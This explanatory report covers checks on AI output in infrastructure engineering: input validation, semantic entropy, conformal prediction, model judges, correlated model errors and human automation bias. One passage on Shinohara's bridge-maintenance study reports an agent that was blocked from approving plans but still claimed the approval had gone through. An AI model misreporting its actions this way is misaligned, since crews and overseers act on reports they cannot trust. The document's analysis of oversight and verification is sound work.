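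As with the beam, wrong inputs can produce a wrong answer. If the agent used the flow from a mild day, 110 MW, the simulator would show the switching as safe, but the remaining line would be overloaded in cold weather. In the water network, a valve that the records show as open may have been shut for years. A control room should therefore run the simulation on current measurements and repeat it just before acting.

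*Auditable Closed-Loop AI Agents for Urban Bridge Digital Twins* (Shinohara, 2026) applies the idea to bridge maintenance in a computer-generated town with 50 bridges whose true condition is known. A planning program rejects any schedule that exceeds the annual budget or closes two main bridges on the same route in the same year. It also estimates the risk that would remain under each plan. Doing no work cost nothing and disrupted no traffic, but it left a risk score of 11,310. The plan selected by the simulated decision process cost about 156 million yen and left a score of 6,375.

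In a separate experiment, Shinohara tested a check on an agent's answers by scripting faults such as missing evidence, the wrong component, a nonexistent bridge and a false report that somebody had approved a plan. Without the check, 5 of 18 answers were unsafe. The check, a program that confirmed that each bridge and each piece of evidence existed and that they belonged together, reduced this to zero but raised refusals from three to eight. Adding a repair step that looked up the correct record lowered refusals to six, which is also the number of tasks that should have been refused.

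This is weak evidence that the check would work in practice. Shinohara designed both the faults and the program that catches them, used one randomly generated town, and published the results in *Street Art & Urban Creativity*, a journal whose field is far from structural engineering. Shinohara acknowledges that the zero applies only to those 18 tasks. The planning software also processed records of 1,733 real bridges in Utsunomiya, Japan, but that trial did not include the fault test, and nobody acted on the results or compared them with the bridges' true condition.

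The software did not allow the agent to approve plans and blocked an attempt to do so, but the agent still reported that the approval had gone through. A maintenance crew could act on such a message. Software that restricts what an agent can do should therefore also check the agent's report against the log of what happened.

### Catching wrong inputs

Missing inputs are the easiest to catch. Jeon and colleagues' software passes data to the next agent only if every required field is present and in the right format, and it prompts the user for anything missing or ambiguous. Luo and colleagues tested their system on 33 awkward requests, including contradictory and incomplete ones. Three failed, and all 33 passed after the researchers fixed the causes. New requests would have been a better test of the fixes. Neither system would flag a mistaken span of 9 m, because the value is complete, clear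 and in the right format.

A drawing gives the user a chance to notice such an error before the solver runs. Luo and colleagues' preview shows the type of structure, its dimensions, supports and loads. An invented support under a free end would stand out, and so might a girder without its load. A wrong span is harder to notice, because drawings of 9 m and 12 m beams look much the same when software scales them to fit the screen. The experiments can't show how often users would catch these errors, because a script accepted the default wherever a person would have answered.

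A stricter form of confirmation hides the model's value at first. The engineer reads the span from the original drawing and types it in, and a program compares the two numbers. This takes longer than clicking "confirm", so it makes sense only for the few inputs that could make a structure unsafe. It also doesn't help if the drawing is wrong.

Range checks take less work because they need no person. A program can reject a beam with a span of 12,000 m, which probably means that the model entered millimetres as metres. It can't reject a 12 m span misread as 9 m, because 9 m is an ordinary span. Comparing related values can catch errors that range checks miss. If the beam is one of three equal spans in a bridge 36 m long, and the model has read one of them as 9 m, the spans add up to only 33 m. The total length has to come from a separate source, such as the asset register. If the model calculated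 it from its own reading, the totals would match and the check would miss the error.

Measuring the actual structure is the strongest check, and the deflection formula shows which measurements to take first. A 1% error in the span changes the calculated deflection by about 4%, compared with about 3% for the same error in the depth and 1% for the load or stiffness. A smaller margin requires a more precise survey. The 610 mm beam would exceed its limit if the span were 35 mm longer than stated, while a 12 m beam that used only half its allowance would still pass if the span were 3 m longer.

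On an existing bridge, the survey should also cover whatever may differ from the records, such as lost steel or, as at Fern Hollow, thicker asphalt. If the software takes its dimensions from the asset register, it should read the date of each measurement and request a new measurement when the old one is out of date.

A load test can check several inputs at once. Suppose the original 500 mm beam already exists, and engineers place a 20 kN weight at its middle. A model with the span misread as 9 m predicts a deflection of 3.9 mm, but an uncracked 12 m beam would deflect by 9.2 mm. The gap shows that something in the model is wrong, but it doesn't identify the error, because cracked concrete or a loose support would also increase the deflection. A close match is good evidence that the inputs are right, but not proof, since an overestimated stiffness can offset an overestimated span. Engineers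 should therefore also measure the span directly, which takes a few minutes with a laser on most beams.

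## Confidence scores and second models: theory and tests

No solver can check whether a model has described a corroded bearing correctly or recommended a sensible repair. Developers instead estimate the chance of an error from how much the model's answers vary when the question is repeated, or they have a second model review the answers. Both methods help decide which answers a person should look at first, but neither is good evidence that an answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time and other models often make it too.

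### Asking the same question ten times

A vision-language model usually selects each token partly at random, so it can give different descriptions of the same photograph. If six of ten descriptions place the corrosion on a bearing, three on the end of a girder and one on a drainpipe, the model's answer is clearly unreliable and an engineer should look at the photograph.

Software that counts these answers has to ignore differences in wording, since "the bearing is rusty" and "corrosion at the bearing" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. They then measure uncertainty over the groups. In the simple counting version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also sets out, p₁ to pₘ are the shares of answers in each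 of m groups:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ)

The shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90. For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0 when all have the same meaning to 2.30 when all have different meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, biology and mathematical word problems. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. It therefore misranks about one in five pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The models in these tests, such as LLaMA 2, are now old.

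The grouping can also go wrong. In one example, some answers gave the exact launch date of a television service and others gave only the year. The software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. The descriptions "a crack" and "a crack 0.4 mm wide" could cause the same false alarm.

A long report needs an extra step, because two good summaries may mention different facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared three new answers to each question with the original claim. For an inspection summary with 40 claims and two questions per claim, the method needs 240 extra answers. Like a quotation check, it can't reveal a defect that the summary left out.

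### Errors that never vary

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives a simple example of an error that repeated sampling can't expose. A model asked to divide a third by a half instead divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6. The right answer is two-thirds, but the model repeated its mistake in the sampled answers, so the semantic entropy was zero. Similarly, a vision-language model that always mistakes a certain kind of bearing for a railing support would give ten matching but wrong descriptions.

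*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors, defined as those where the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. On errors that varied between samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. The drop is largely a result of selecting these errors for their agreement. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If newer models follow that pattern, a growing share of their errors will be ones that repeated sampling can't detect.

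Self-consistent errors are common in some tests. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten repeats. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found confident errors even where the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. Rewording the question or sending a second photograph of the same component might therefore expose some errors that plain repetition misses. An owner should also check that the software samples at random. If it always takes the most likely token, as in the design experiments of Luo and colleagues, repeating the question adds no information.

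Agreement does still carry some information. Take a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and suppose that all ten answers match for 80% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. The probability that a unanimous answer is wrong is

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

When the model's answers all agree, the risk of error falls from 10% to 4%. Asking another ten times would hardly reduce it further, because the model repeats nearly all the remaining errors.

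Some researchers look for signs of error inside the model instead. *The Alignment Paradox* measured how widely the model's last layer spreads probability over possible tokens. In two small models, this measure detected confident errors with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, compared with 0.535 and 0.516 for agreement between repeated answers. Tan and colleagues trained one small classifier on the internal values of the model that wrote the answer, and another on those of a second model that read it. On one set of science questions, adding a large model from a different series raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879. These methods need access to the model's internal values, so an owner can use them only with models it runs itself.

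### Turning a score into a guarantee

None of these scores is a probability of error, but conformal prediction turns such a score into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the standard procedure, which works for any model and any score.

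An owner might apply it to condition ratings from photographs as follows:

1. Collect n photographs that the model has not seen in training and that inspectors have already rated.
2. Have the model assign a probability to each possible rating. The score for a photograph is 1 minus the probability of the inspector's rating, so it is high when the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate a, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
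4. For a new photograph, keep every rating whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 photographs and a miss rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the software keeps every rating with a probability of at least 15%. A new photograph with probabilities of 55% for "fair", 30% for "poor", 10% for "good" and 5% for "critical" gets the set {fair, poor}.

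The guarantee comes from ranking the new photograph's score together with the other 99. If the new photograph comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right rating. This holds even for a poor model, but its sets will be large and may contain nearly every rating.

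The 90% is an average over all the groups of 99 photographs the owner might have collected. For any one group, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. More photographs narrow this range.

A lower miss rate requires many more cases. For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the position is ⌈(n + 1) × 0.999⌉, which exceeds n unless the owner has at least 999 rated photographs. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score, so one photograph that an inspector rated wrongly could set it so high that every set contains almost every rating. Few owners will have enough carefully checked cases for the errors that matter most.

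### An unfamiliar bridge type

The guarantee fails if the new photographs differ from the old ones. A model trained only on photographs of steel girders may give a wrong answer about a stone arch with high confidence, and the threshold won't correct for this. A new camera, an updated model or a different inspection contractor could have a similar effect.

The method can also reach the right average while working badly for one group. Suppose 950 of 1,000 new photographs show steel bridges and 50 show stone arches. If the sets contain the right rating for 92% of the steel bridges but only 52% of the arches, the total is 874 + 26 = 900, exactly the promised 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe setting a separate threshold for each group as a remedy. At a 10% miss rate, each group needs at least nine rated cases, and with only nine, the threshold is again the highest score. Photographs of a bridge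 type with no rated cases should go straight to an engineer.

Two more problems are specific to inspection data. First, 99 photographs of five bridges are not 99 separate cases, because many share the same paint, lighting and inspector. The owner should choose photographs from as many bridges as possible. Second, the rating treated as correct is only the inspector's judgment, so a set of ratings that includes it may still exclude the true condition.

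### Deciding when to withhold an answer

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the conformal guarantee doesn't apply separately to the cases where the set contains a single answer. An owner therefore can't rely on it to support an abstention rule that accepts the model's answer in those cases and sends the rest to a person. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 500 get a single rating and 500 get several. A 10% miss rate allows 100 misses, and all of them could be among the single ratings. The owner would then be accepting answers with a 20% error rate, because the 90% guarantee covers only the full set of photographs.

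A safer method is to choose a confidence cut-off, then count the errors among the cases above it, using rated photographs that were not used to choose the cut-off. As with any test that finds no errors, it takes 299 accepted cases to show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two ideas, with one threshold for accepting a case and another for the size of the answer set.

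The best cut-off depends on what a review costs and how often the reviewer is wrong, both of which *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes in its calculation. In a simplified version, let p be the probability that the model is wrong, e the probability that the reviewer is wrong, C the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. If the reviewer's answer replaces the model's, a review is worthwhile when

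p > e + R / C

If an error costs £20,000, a review costs £100 and the reviewer is wrong 4% of the time, the cut-off is 4.5%. The reviewer's error rate accounts for 4 of those 4.5 percentage points, so cheaper reviews would hardly lower the cut-off. An owner would gain more by giving reviewers better evidence, such as the original photographs or a site visit.

A reviewer may also do better with the whole set than with one suggested answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) provides evidence that people can use such sets effectively. An inspector who sees the set {fair, poor} knows to decide between those two ratings, which a "low confidence" label wouldn't show.

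The filter in Yasuno's bridge system uses simpler rules to withhold repair priorities. It first looks for descriptions that are unusually short, unusually long or repetitive. A small language model then judges the borderline cases. Yasuno reports that 12.5% of 800 test descriptions were of low quality, but this figure isn't an error rate. Yasuno set the length limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of those same descriptions, so the limits flag up to a tenth of them regardless of quality.

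Both stages check only the text, not the photograph, so they can catch an incoherent description but probably not a fluent one that mistakes a girder for a railing. The owner should follow up each withheld score with a new photograph or a visit, because the photographs that are hardest to read may come from the darkest and dampest parts of a bridge, where corrosion is often worst. If the planning software treats "no score" as "no priority", the filter could delay the repairs that are most needed.

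### Asking the model to check itself

Another common approach is to tell the model to review its answer and correct any mistakes. Luo and colleagues conclude that this is unreliable for reasoning tasks without outside feedback, such as a solver's result, citing experiments by Huang and colleagues and a survey by Kamoi and colleagues. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and reports that models changed right answers to wrong ones at least as often as the reverse. It notes an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than producing the answer. Checking that the spans on a drawing add up to the total length might qualify, but judging whether a stain is a crack probably wouldn't.

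Self-review is harder to justify for accurate models because they have more right answers to spoil. If a model is right with probability A, and the review spoils a share s of its right answers and repairs a share r of its wrong ones, accuracy improves only if

(1 − A) × r > A × s

If a review makes 2% of a model's right answers wrong, it raises the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time only if it corrects more than 3% of the errors. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it has to correct more than 38%.

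There is little evidence on engineering documents. Joseph warns that a model checking its answers from memory may confirm wrong ones. He reports a precision of 0.36 with such a check, 0.40 with retrieval but no review, and 0.48 with retrieval and a review. But the paper has no result for answers with neither, so it can't show whether the check from memory helped or did harm.

Much of this research predates current models, which may be better at finding their own mistakes. An owner can test this on cases with known answers by counting how many wrong answers the review corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. The owner could also keep the original answer and use the review only to flag doubts for an engineer, so that a mistaken review wastes some time but doesn't introduce an error.

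### A second model as judge

A separate model can judge an answer it did not write. Pavlíček and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 300 claims from fact-checking organisations. Each model received the same written evidence, including some irrelevant passages, and had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. This resembles judging whether an inspector's notes support a repair recommendation, although none of the claims concerned infrastructure.

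In the most elaborate method, two models proposed findings for and against the claim, each with a quotation, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. An auditor model then judged what each quotation established, without knowing which side had proposed it. A program derived the verdict from the findings that survived, or abstained if there were none.

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
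|---|---|
| One judge with 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| One judge with 27 billion parameters, from the same family | 156 |
| The smaller judge, asked five times, with a majority vote | 196 |
| The smaller judge, overruled whenever the roles reached a verdict | 195 |
| The roles alone | 153 to 164 |

The larger judge did worse because it abstained much more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. On its own, the method with roles abstained on almost half the claims. When it could overrule a judge, it raised every judge's score by 3 to 10 percentage points, but it also overturned 4% to 5% of the judge's correct verdicts. For the smaller judge, a majority vote did equally well at a similar cost.

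When the roles reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. Using a larger auditor, or one from a different model family, did not improve accuracy or independence from the judge. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only the irrelevant passages, the models still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, perhaps partly from memory. A second model might similarly approve a repair recommendation when the supporting photographs are missing, so a program should confirm that the evidence is there before any model judges it.

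These were fairly small open models, and current frontier models would probably score higher. But the experiment shows that extra roles are justified only if they outperform repeated answers that use the same amount of computing.

Model judges can also mislead an owner about a product's error rate. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake. Suppose a drafting model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge gives the same wrong answer to 5 of those 20. The judge would pass a quarter of the drafting model's errors. An engineer should therefore also mark a sample of the answers, including some that the judge approved.

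### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues tested over 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies with different architectures.

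Newer models show the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. An owner can therefore get worse answers from a vote that includes weak models than from the best model alone.

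Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answer. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

The most direct measurement for checking comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who had models choose the better of two responses. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

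equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main group of ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.206, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

For two judges that are each wrong with probability q and whose errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is q² + ρq(1 − q). If q is 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, this rises to about 4.8%. So when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time and can't be used to flag those cases.

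Changing supplier didn't help much. Pairs of frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, and pairs from the same company had 0.40. Pairing a frontier model with a small open model lowered the correlation to 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier models doubled the equivalent number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. Small models could still be useful for flagging possible errors, though many of the flags would be false.

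Other kinds of automated judge may have the same weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with a different kind of model built for grading, and found that the LLMs also made nearly all of that model's confident errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw, because an unexpected event makes all reasonable forecasts wrong in the same direction, and because the figures for people come from a different study.

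Tan and colleagues found a more encouraging result: only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors of a larger model from another series. This is compatible with the 60% from Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model answered correctly. Their questions also had no fixed options, which leaves more ways to be wrong. The 9.6% is a minimum for shared failure, since it excludes cases in which the second model was wrong in a different way or only some of the time. A second model can catch many errors, but an owner can't assume that its errors are independent of the first model's.

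The problem is older than LLMs. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of the same program from one specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million test cases. Most versions failed very rarely, but several failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. People who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult, so using separate people or models doesn't guarantee independent errors.

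### What two checks leave behind

The effect of shared errors on a pair of checks can be calculated. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs contain a serious error and that two checks each catch 80% of these errors. If the checks are independent, the share of outputs with an undetected error is

5% × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2%

Now suppose that 10% of the errors are invisible to both checks, for example because the corrosion is outside the photograph that both models receive. Each check still catches 80% of all errors, so it must catch 0.8 / 0.9, or 88.9%, of the visible ones and miss 11.1%. The undetected share becomes

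5% × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111²) = 5% × 0.111 ≈ 0.56%

This is nearly three times as many errors, although neither check performs any worse on its own. The difference becomes larger when the owner adds a third check. For 10,000 outputs, 500 of which contain a serious error:

| Checks | Errors left |
|---|---|
| One check | 100 |
| Two independent checks | 20 |
| Two checks that share a blind spot for 10% of errors | 56 |
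| Three checks that share this blind spot | 51 |
| The two checks with the blind spot, plus an independent one that catches only 50% | 28 |

A third check of the same kind removes only five more errors, because it cannot detect 50 of the 56 that remain. An independent check that catches half of all errors removes 28. An owner with money for one more check should therefore choose one that uses different evidence, even if it is less accurate overall. For a damage description, this could be a photograph from another angle, a sensor reading or an inspector at the bridge. Professional guidance that rules out checking with the same underlying model addresses only part of the problem, because two different models given the same incomplete photograph would still lack the same information.

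More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, independently of the others, two checks together flag about 930 of the 9,500 sound outputs and three flag about 1,350. Someone has to review these as well as the real errors, and hurried reviewers may start to approve flagged outputs without examining them properly.

An owner can estimate the overlap by running both checks on outputs with known errors, such as past mistakes and errors that engineers inserted on purpose. If each check catches 80% of 200 errors, both would miss about 8 if they were independent, but about 22 with the shared blind spot in this example. This test includes only errors that somebody has already found or imagined, so it doesn't replace visits to a random sample of structures.

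## Experiments on human reviewers

Software catches some false output, but a qualified person usually decides whether to accept the rest. Experiments suggest that this person will often miss errors. Bridge inspectors overlook many cracks even without AI, and physicians reason less accurately when a language model gives them wrong advice. Human review is still worthwhile, provided reviewers have enough time and can see evidence other than the output.

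### What inspectors miss without AI

Owners judge a model's condition ratings against an inspector's, so disagreement among inspectors matters. In the US Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), 49 state inspectors examined the same test bridges and rated the main parts from 0 to 9. On average, each part received four or five different ratings. The agency predicts that 68% of ratings will fall within one point of the average and 95% within two.

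This implies a standard deviation of about one point, so two inspectors who rate the same part separately will differ by two points or more about 30% of the time. *BridgeEQA* cites research in which expert inspectors typically agreed within one point, which is compatible with this estimate. If a model rates a deck 6 and the correct rating is 5, a reviewer has little reason to object, because colleagues differ by that much anyway. FHWA also found that inspectors avoided extreme ratings and tended to rate poor parts too favourably. A model trained on their ratings could learn the same biases, and a reviewer who shares them would not notice.

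Finding a particular defect is harder than giving an overall rating. In one FHWA task, 44 inspectors examined details with small weld cracks more than 300 times in total and correctly identified a crack only 12 times. Thirty-seven of the inspectors found no cracks.

Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, hung steel specimens with known cracks from a frame 25 feet above the ground. Thirty trained inspectors examined the painted specimens from a lift, taking about four hours each. On average they found 65% of the 70 cracks. The best inspector found 86% and the worst 31%. Inspectors had a 50% chance of finding a 1-inch crack, and their chance reached 90% only when cracks were 5½ inches long. They also reported an average of 90 nonexistent cracks, about two for every real crack they found.

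Inspectors with more years in the job were very slightly less likely to find a crack. Each extra hour of inspection added about 4 percentage points to the chance of finding one. The inspectors knew that researchers were watching and that they should look for cracks, so they may miss more on an ordinary day.

Software might help inspectors find cracks. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, report that an image detector, which is not a generative model, outperformed Campbell and colleagues' inspectors on cracks shorter than 150 mm. But the test favoured the software, because its photographs came from past inspections and an inspector had already found every crack in them and marked its length on the steel. Kompanets and colleagues also cite a case study in which an inspector found 90% of cracks with a detector's help and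 60% without it. The gain is large, but one inspector's results are weak evidence for others. Caltrans is working on a similar combination of inspector and software in *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence*, a project that runs until September 2027.

### Checking calculations

None of these trials tested whether engineers catch calculation errors, so the 65% can't serve as a catch rate for design checks. Engineers who check their own work are likely to repeat the assumption that caused the mistake. A second engineer who starts from the drawings may avoid that assumption, but one who starts by reading the first calculation could easily adopt it.

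A design office can estimate its own catch rates by giving two engineers the same AI-drafted calculations and asking them to list the errors separately. Suppose engineer A finds 12 errors and engineer B finds 10, and that 6 of these are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 50%, and A found 6 of B's 10, or 60%. The estimated number of errors is

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

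Together the two engineers found 16 errors, which leaves an estimated 4 undetected. The formula assumes that the engineers search independently. But some errors are easier for everyone to see, so their lists overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate comes out too low. The office should treat 4 as a minimum. It can repeat the exercise with the original designer as one of the two checkers to see how many errors designers catch in their own work.

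### Trials with wrong advice

The clearest experiments on wrong advice from LLMs involve physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

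The group with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. The researchers' protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), dates from three weeks before the trial began, which left less room to choose a favourable outcome afterwards.

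AI advice can still do more good than harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each, then let them change their answers after seeing an LLM's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the LLM was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

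The balance between errors corrected and errors introduced was worse in a pathology experiment that did not involve an LLM. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts used AI advice to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, a visual task similar to estimating how much of a girder has rusted. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct a wrong judgment 29 times and to abandon a correct one 38 times (about 7% of assessments). Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

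A load-rating engineer who reads an LLM's summary is in a similar position to these physicians. The text is fluent, time is short, and the engineer will have to answer for the decision. The effect may differ in size, though. An engineer can often rerun a calculation or visit the bridge, whereas physicians who work from a written case can't examine the patient. But a wrong load rating can go unnoticed for decades, while a physician may learn within weeks that a diagnosis was wrong. The Pakistani trial also put errors into half of the cases, and reviewers who see one error in a hundred entries may stop expecting any.

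### Why people accept wrong output

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a model's description that calls a rusty girder a railing. A reviewer makes an error of omission by not looking for a hole in the girder because the model didn't mention one.

One explanation is that people have limited attention and spend less of it on work that a machine seems to have already done. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes this account to Parasuraman and Manzey's review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, and adds that an LLM's fluent explanations make its advice more credible. A reviewer who focuses on entries that look doubtful will therefore miss many of an LLM's errors.

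The bias grows when verification takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction required extra work. This is understandable, because approving an entry without checking it takes a few seconds and on most days has no bad consequences. If one entry in 50 is wrong and a proper check takes six minutes, a reviewer spends five hours checking for every error. With a better model that is wrong once in 500 entries, that rises to 50 hours.

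There is evidence that professionals resist automation bias better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four others. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. Chanda and colleagues' physicians fit this pattern to some extent, keeping their right answer about two-thirds of the time when the LLM was wrong. Engineers would probably also do better than online workers, but it would still be serious if they abandoned a third of their correct load ratings when the LLM was wrong.

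### How many reviewers are enough

Samsami argues that an organisation should have an auditable document that compares, in numbers, how much output its reviewers can check with how much is produced. Otherwise, a reviewer who lacks the time, information or standing to object may give the software legitimacy without controlling it.

Suppose a system drafts 400 defect entries a day, and properly checking each one against the photograph and the previous inspection takes six minutes. Checking them all would take 40 hours, or five people working eight hours each. Two reviewers working the same hours would have only 2.4 minutes per entry.

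The table shows what this could mean if 20 of the 400 entries contain a serious error, a full check catches 80% of these errors, and a hurried check catches 30%.

| Arrangement | Entries checked | Serious errors caught | Serious errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers, six minutes per entry | 400 | 16 | 4 |
| Two reviewers, 2.4 minutes per entry | 400 | 6 | 14 |
| Two reviewers, six minutes each on a random 160 | 160 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
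| Two reviewers, six minutes each on the 160 riskiest, which contain 60% of the errors | 160 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Two reviewers, with the system limited to 160 entries a day | 160 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Two reviewers catch more errors by checking the riskiest entries than by hurrying through all 400, unless a hurried check catches more than 48% of the errors. Only the last arrangement keeps the number of accepted errors low, but it leaves 240 entries for another day or for inspectors to write themselves, so the owner loses much of the speed it bought the system for.

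Even five reviewers may be too few, because that number assumes eight hours of uninterrupted reading and leaves no time to correct errors. If reviewers reject 10% of the entries and each takes 20 minutes to correct, that adds 13 hours, for a total of about 53 hours a day, or nearly seven people. If an inspector needs eight minutes to write an entry from scratch, writing all 400 would also take about 53 hours, and the system would save no labour. An owner should repeat this calculation with its own times before buying a system.

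### Making reviewers more likely to catch errors

Several changes to the review itself could raise the catch rate. The times below are assumptions for the same 400 entries.

| Change | Extra time per entry | Extra time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer records a judgment before seeing the output | 1 minute | 6.7 hours |
| Reviewer writes a reason for approving | 30 seconds | 3.3 hours |
| Software highlights the source | None, and it may save time | None |
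| Software shows a warning light | 5 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Owner adds 8 entries with planted errors | 6 minutes for each planted entry | 48 minutes |

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. It did not eliminate the problem for Chanda and colleagues' physicians, who all answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. People who decide first still seem to benefit from the AI's advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with an AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the clinicians outperformed those with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Recording a judgment first also gives the owner a record of how often reviewers change their minds and whether they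 were right to. Doing this for every entry would take too long, at nearly seven hours a day, so it makes most sense for condition ratings and for inputs that could make a structure unsafe.

The case for requiring written reasons is weaker. Samsami cites evidence that deliberate friction reduces over-reliance, but a busy reviewer can meet the requirement by pasting the same sentence 400 times or having an LLM write the reasons. It would be better to ask for a fact that the reviewer can get only from the evidence, such as the crack width on the gauge in the photograph.

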